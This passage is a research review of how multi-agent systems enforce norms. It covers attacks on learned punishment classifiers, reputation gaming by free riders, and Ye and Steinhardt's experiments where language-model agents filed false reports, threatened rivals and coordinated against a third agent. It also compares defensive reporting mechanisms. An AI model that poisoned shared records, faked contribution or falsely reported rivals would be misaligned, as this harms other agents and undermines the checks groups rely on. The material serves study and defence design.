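An established norm is harder to overturn. Once agents zap grey neighbors 30% of the time and red ones 2%, overturning the norm would take 210 extra zaps on red planters. To deliver them, five of the sixteen agents would have to zap every red planter they met, or four if they also stopped zapping grey. An attacker would therefore do best to act early, before the bandwagon effect takes hold. If the distorted rule lasted until the classifiers stopped learning, the group could no longer correct it.

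Distorting the rule would be much harder with the loss in the paper's main text. It would take 345 extra zaps on red planters before the classifiers labeled them as players to zap.

Free riders could also influence the record without firing. When two grey agents face each other within range and do not fire, each adds an approval event at every step. After 125 steps they would have added 250 events, which would halve the rate for grey to 4%, the same as for red. This might not work in practice, because the images would look much alike and the classifiers might learn to treat them as a special case.

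In the simulation, the environment records each zap, so an agent can add one to the record only by firing. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a real-world version as a database that all cars can read and write. Somebody could add false entries to it without honking at anyone.

As a defense, the classifiers could learn from the median agent's rate of punishing instead of the pooled rate, since each entry in the record identifies the agent that had the chance to punish. A single attacker would then have almost no effect. The classifiers would need a longer record, though, because 1,000 opportunities include only about 16 chances for each agent to zap a grey neighbor.

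### Looking like a contributor

In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent's color shows only the last kind of work it did, so an agent can plant once and then free ride for a long time without its color revealing it. At the published growth rates, an agent that has planted once in a field that is 90% one color can keep eating for about 530 steps on average before it turns grey.

In the clean-up game, a cleaned tile stays clean for about 120 steps on average, and an agent turns grey after eating 21 apples in a row without cleaning. An agent that ate an apple every ten steps and cleaned one tile after every 20 apples would never turn grey. It would keep less than one tile clean on average but look the same as an agent that cleaned constantly.

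The rapid recoloring that Vinitsky and colleagues saw in early versions of the planting game was one such exploit. They addressed it by making agents less likely to turn grey as one color takes over. This protects honest planters that can't find anything left to replant, but it also lets free riders go unnoticed for longer. A color that reflected how much an agent had worked over the last few hundred steps would be harder to fake.

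Reputations have the same weakness if they depend on a single action. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's game, an agent that defected nine times against a steady cooperator and then cooperated once would earn 39 points, compared with 30 for cooperating every time. If only the latest action counted, the agent would begin the next episode with a good reputation. The game instead uses a lifetime total, so the agent's reputation would fall by 8.

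### Waiting for punishment to stop

APC agents punish an opponent less often if punishment hasn't worked, so an agent that keeps free riding can eventually profit. In Tang and colleagues' public goods game, free riding saves an agent 0.4 per round, and each of the four other agents can fine it 0.7. If the agent never stops free riding, it saves more than it loses to fines, on average, from the tenth window on, and after 45 windows it has recovered its earlier losses.

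In Tang and colleagues' tests, the opponents that always defected could not learn, so the tests don't show whether a learning agent would discover this strategy. Keeping the probability of punishment at 0.2 or higher would remove the incentive, because the expected fine would be at least 0.56.

### Removing rivals with false reports

Misdirected punishment can itself be a way to get ahead. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention that agents competing for partners may punish others to lower their standing. Ye and Steinhardt tested a more drastic version, in which agents could have a rival removed by reporting it. They used three simulated environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

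- In the marketing game, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social media platform. In each round, 64 simulated users each vote for at most one post, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it gets.
- In the chatbot game, 16 to 64 agents answer user requests in pairs. Five simulated users vote on each pair of answers, and the winner gets a reward of 1.
- In the fishing game, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that can hold 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 fish per round, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 are left.

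Ye and Steinhardt adapted the written norms from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. At first, any report removed its target for the rest of the game.

Half the agents in each group were compliant and half were not. In the main experiments, all the agents were versions of the language model Qwen3-Next. The non-compliant agents had either extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games, or instructions to behave aggressively. The compliant agents had either matching training on good advice and secure code, or instructions to be friendly.

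The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the norms more often than the compliant ones. In the marketing and chatbot games, a much larger share of their reports was also false, although their training did not involve reporting. Compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators in both games. The result was similar with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose non-compliant agents filed more false reports than accurate ones in these games.

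Some false reports could be mistakes, since Teo also found misdirected punishment in Qwen models that gained nothing from it. But Ye and Steinhardt's compliant and non-compliant agents started from the same model, so a general tendency to make mistakes can't explain the difference between them. In the marketing game, only non-compliant agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting others to get rid of competitors. A few also threatened rivals in private messages or asked other agents to report a third party.

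The evidence from the chatbot game is a little weaker. Agents rarely filed reports in early trials, so the experimenters added a message reminding every agent to think about both its place on the leaderboard and whether to report its last opponent. The comparison between the two halves is still fair because all agents received the reminder, but it may have encouraged them to connect reporting with winning.

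Ye and Steinhardt may also have counted some accurate reports as false. They used a language model to decide who had broken a norm, and compared its judgments with those of a more thorough system. The more thorough system found violations by 13% of the agents that the language model had cleared in the marketing game, 28% in the chatbot game and 37% in the fishing game (calculated here from their published counts).

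### Why reports were mostly accurate in the fishing game

In the fishing game, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. Removing an agent that takes 100 fish per round saves ten times as many fish as removing one that takes 10, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report those that overfish. In the marketing game, however, removing any competitor frees up votes, whether or not it follows the norms. If 16 agents share 64 votes, removing any one of them raises the average for the rest from 4 votes to 4.27 (calculated here).

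Agents in the fishing game could also see everyone's catches, which made offenders easy to identify. Hiding the catches would show how much this mattered. Visibility alone didn't prevent false reports, because agents with aggressive instructions saw the same catches and filed far more of them. These games ended within three rounds because so many agents were removed.

The rate of false reports fits less well with the idea that agents were acting strategically, because it didn't change much with group size. In the marketing game, removing one competitor raises the average vote by about 7% in a group of 16 but by only 2% in a group of 64 (calculated here), so agents have less to gain from a false report in a larger group. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reporting may benefit agents at any group size, or that the models weren't sophisticated enough to adjust.

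### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms for deciding what happens after a report:

1. Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
2. Checked asks a small language model to examine the target's last three rounds, and removes the target only if this verifier finds a clear violation.
3. Backfire works like Checked but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
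4. RepVote gives each agent a reliability score. It adds up the scores of the agents that report a target, and calls the verifier only when the total reaches 2/3.
5. EscRepVote does the same but lowers an agent's reliability by more with each false report.

Under Checked, an agent can keep filing false reports without penalty. In an invented example where the verifier wrongly accepts one in ten false reports and its errors are independent, an agent that reports the same rival in each of 15 rounds has a 79% chance of getting it removed. Backfire stops this, but it also removes agents that make an honest mistake.

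RepVote calculates reliability from an agent's *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces *f* with 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so the first rejected report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The table, calculated here from the two formulas, shows what happens to a new agent that begins with false reports.

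| False reports | Reliability, RepVote | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3 | Reliability, EscRepVote | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

EscRepVote's escalating penalty makes it harder for an agent to hide false reports among accurate ones. Under RepVote, an agent can keep its reliability above 2/3 indefinitely if fewer than a third of its reports are false. A fixed triple penalty would lower this limit to a seventh, and under EscRepVote any constant share of false reports eventually brings reliability below 2/3. Out of 300 reports, an agent could get away with 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 with the fixed triple penalty, and 9 under EscRepVote (calculated here).

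However, the same formula eventually silences honest agents. If the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, its reliability falls below 2/3 after about 107 reports and keeps falling (calculated here). This probably matters little in 15-round games, but it could be a serious problem on a platform where agents report one another for months.

### Where each mechanism did worse

Ye and Steinhardt measured what share of violators (agents that broke a norm at least once) and what share of compliant agents each mechanism removed. Their best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as Naive did when the two removed the same share of violators.

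They score each mechanism using the area under the curve that plots these two shares against each other. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. Each row below describes the non-compliant half of the group.

| Game and non-compliant agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, extra training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
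| Marketing, told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, also given hints about removing rivals | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, extra training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, also given hints about removing rivals | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
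| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, extra training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, also given hints about removing rivals | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Naive scored below 1 in five settings, which is worse than removing agents at random. Checked did well in the marketing and chatbot games against agents told only to win, but poorly against agents that filed many false reports.

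Backfire was the best mechanism in all three games when agents were instructed to abuse reports, because those agents filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. It did worse than random in the chatbot game with agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. In the marketing game with agents told to win at all costs, it had removed about as many violators as EscRepVote by the end, but roughly twice as many compliant agents.

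EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and Ye and Steinhardt recommend it when a designer doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. It was often slower to remove violators, because a false report never removes the agent that filed it. It used less verifier time than Checked in eight settings, but up to 71% more in the others.

Small differences in the table probably don't mean much. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the first setting with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76. A mechanism that does very little can also score well. For example, a hypothetical mechanism that steadily removed 10% of violators and 1% of compliant agents would score 10, while one that removed 90% of violators and 30% of compliant agents would score 3.

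### From reports to learned punishment

These results don't apply directly to agents that learned to punish from reward. Ye and Steinhardt's agents are language models that could read the norms and had learned what a report was before the games began. The games showed them their rewards after each round but did not retrain them. Their false reports therefore came from earlier training or instructions, not from learning over many episodes that false reports increase reward.

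The punishment is different too. Agents lose nothing by filing a report under Naive, and they never learn who reported them, so they can't single out the reporter for retaliation. Removal is permanent, whereas a zapped agent usually returns within 50 steps. Removal protects a group even if nobody learns from it, but fines work only if they change behavior, and Bin Tareaf found that the option to punish lowered contributions in some language-model groups.

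Agents have an incentive to remove rivals in both settings. In the 2017 commons game, agents learned from reward alone to zap competitors when apples were scarce, regardless of what those competitors had done. It might therefore seem natural to add reliability scores to CNM, so that classifiers give less weight to zaps by unreliable punishers.

It is hard to decide which punishers are unreliable. Ye and Steinhardt's verifier compares an agent's actions with written norms, but a CNM group has only its members' past punishments. If the group measured reliability by agreement with those punishments, it would ignore a lone attacker but also anyone who tried to change a bad norm. For example, in a group that had settled on blue berries, an agent that punished blue planters to move the group to red would look as unreliable as one that zapped at random.
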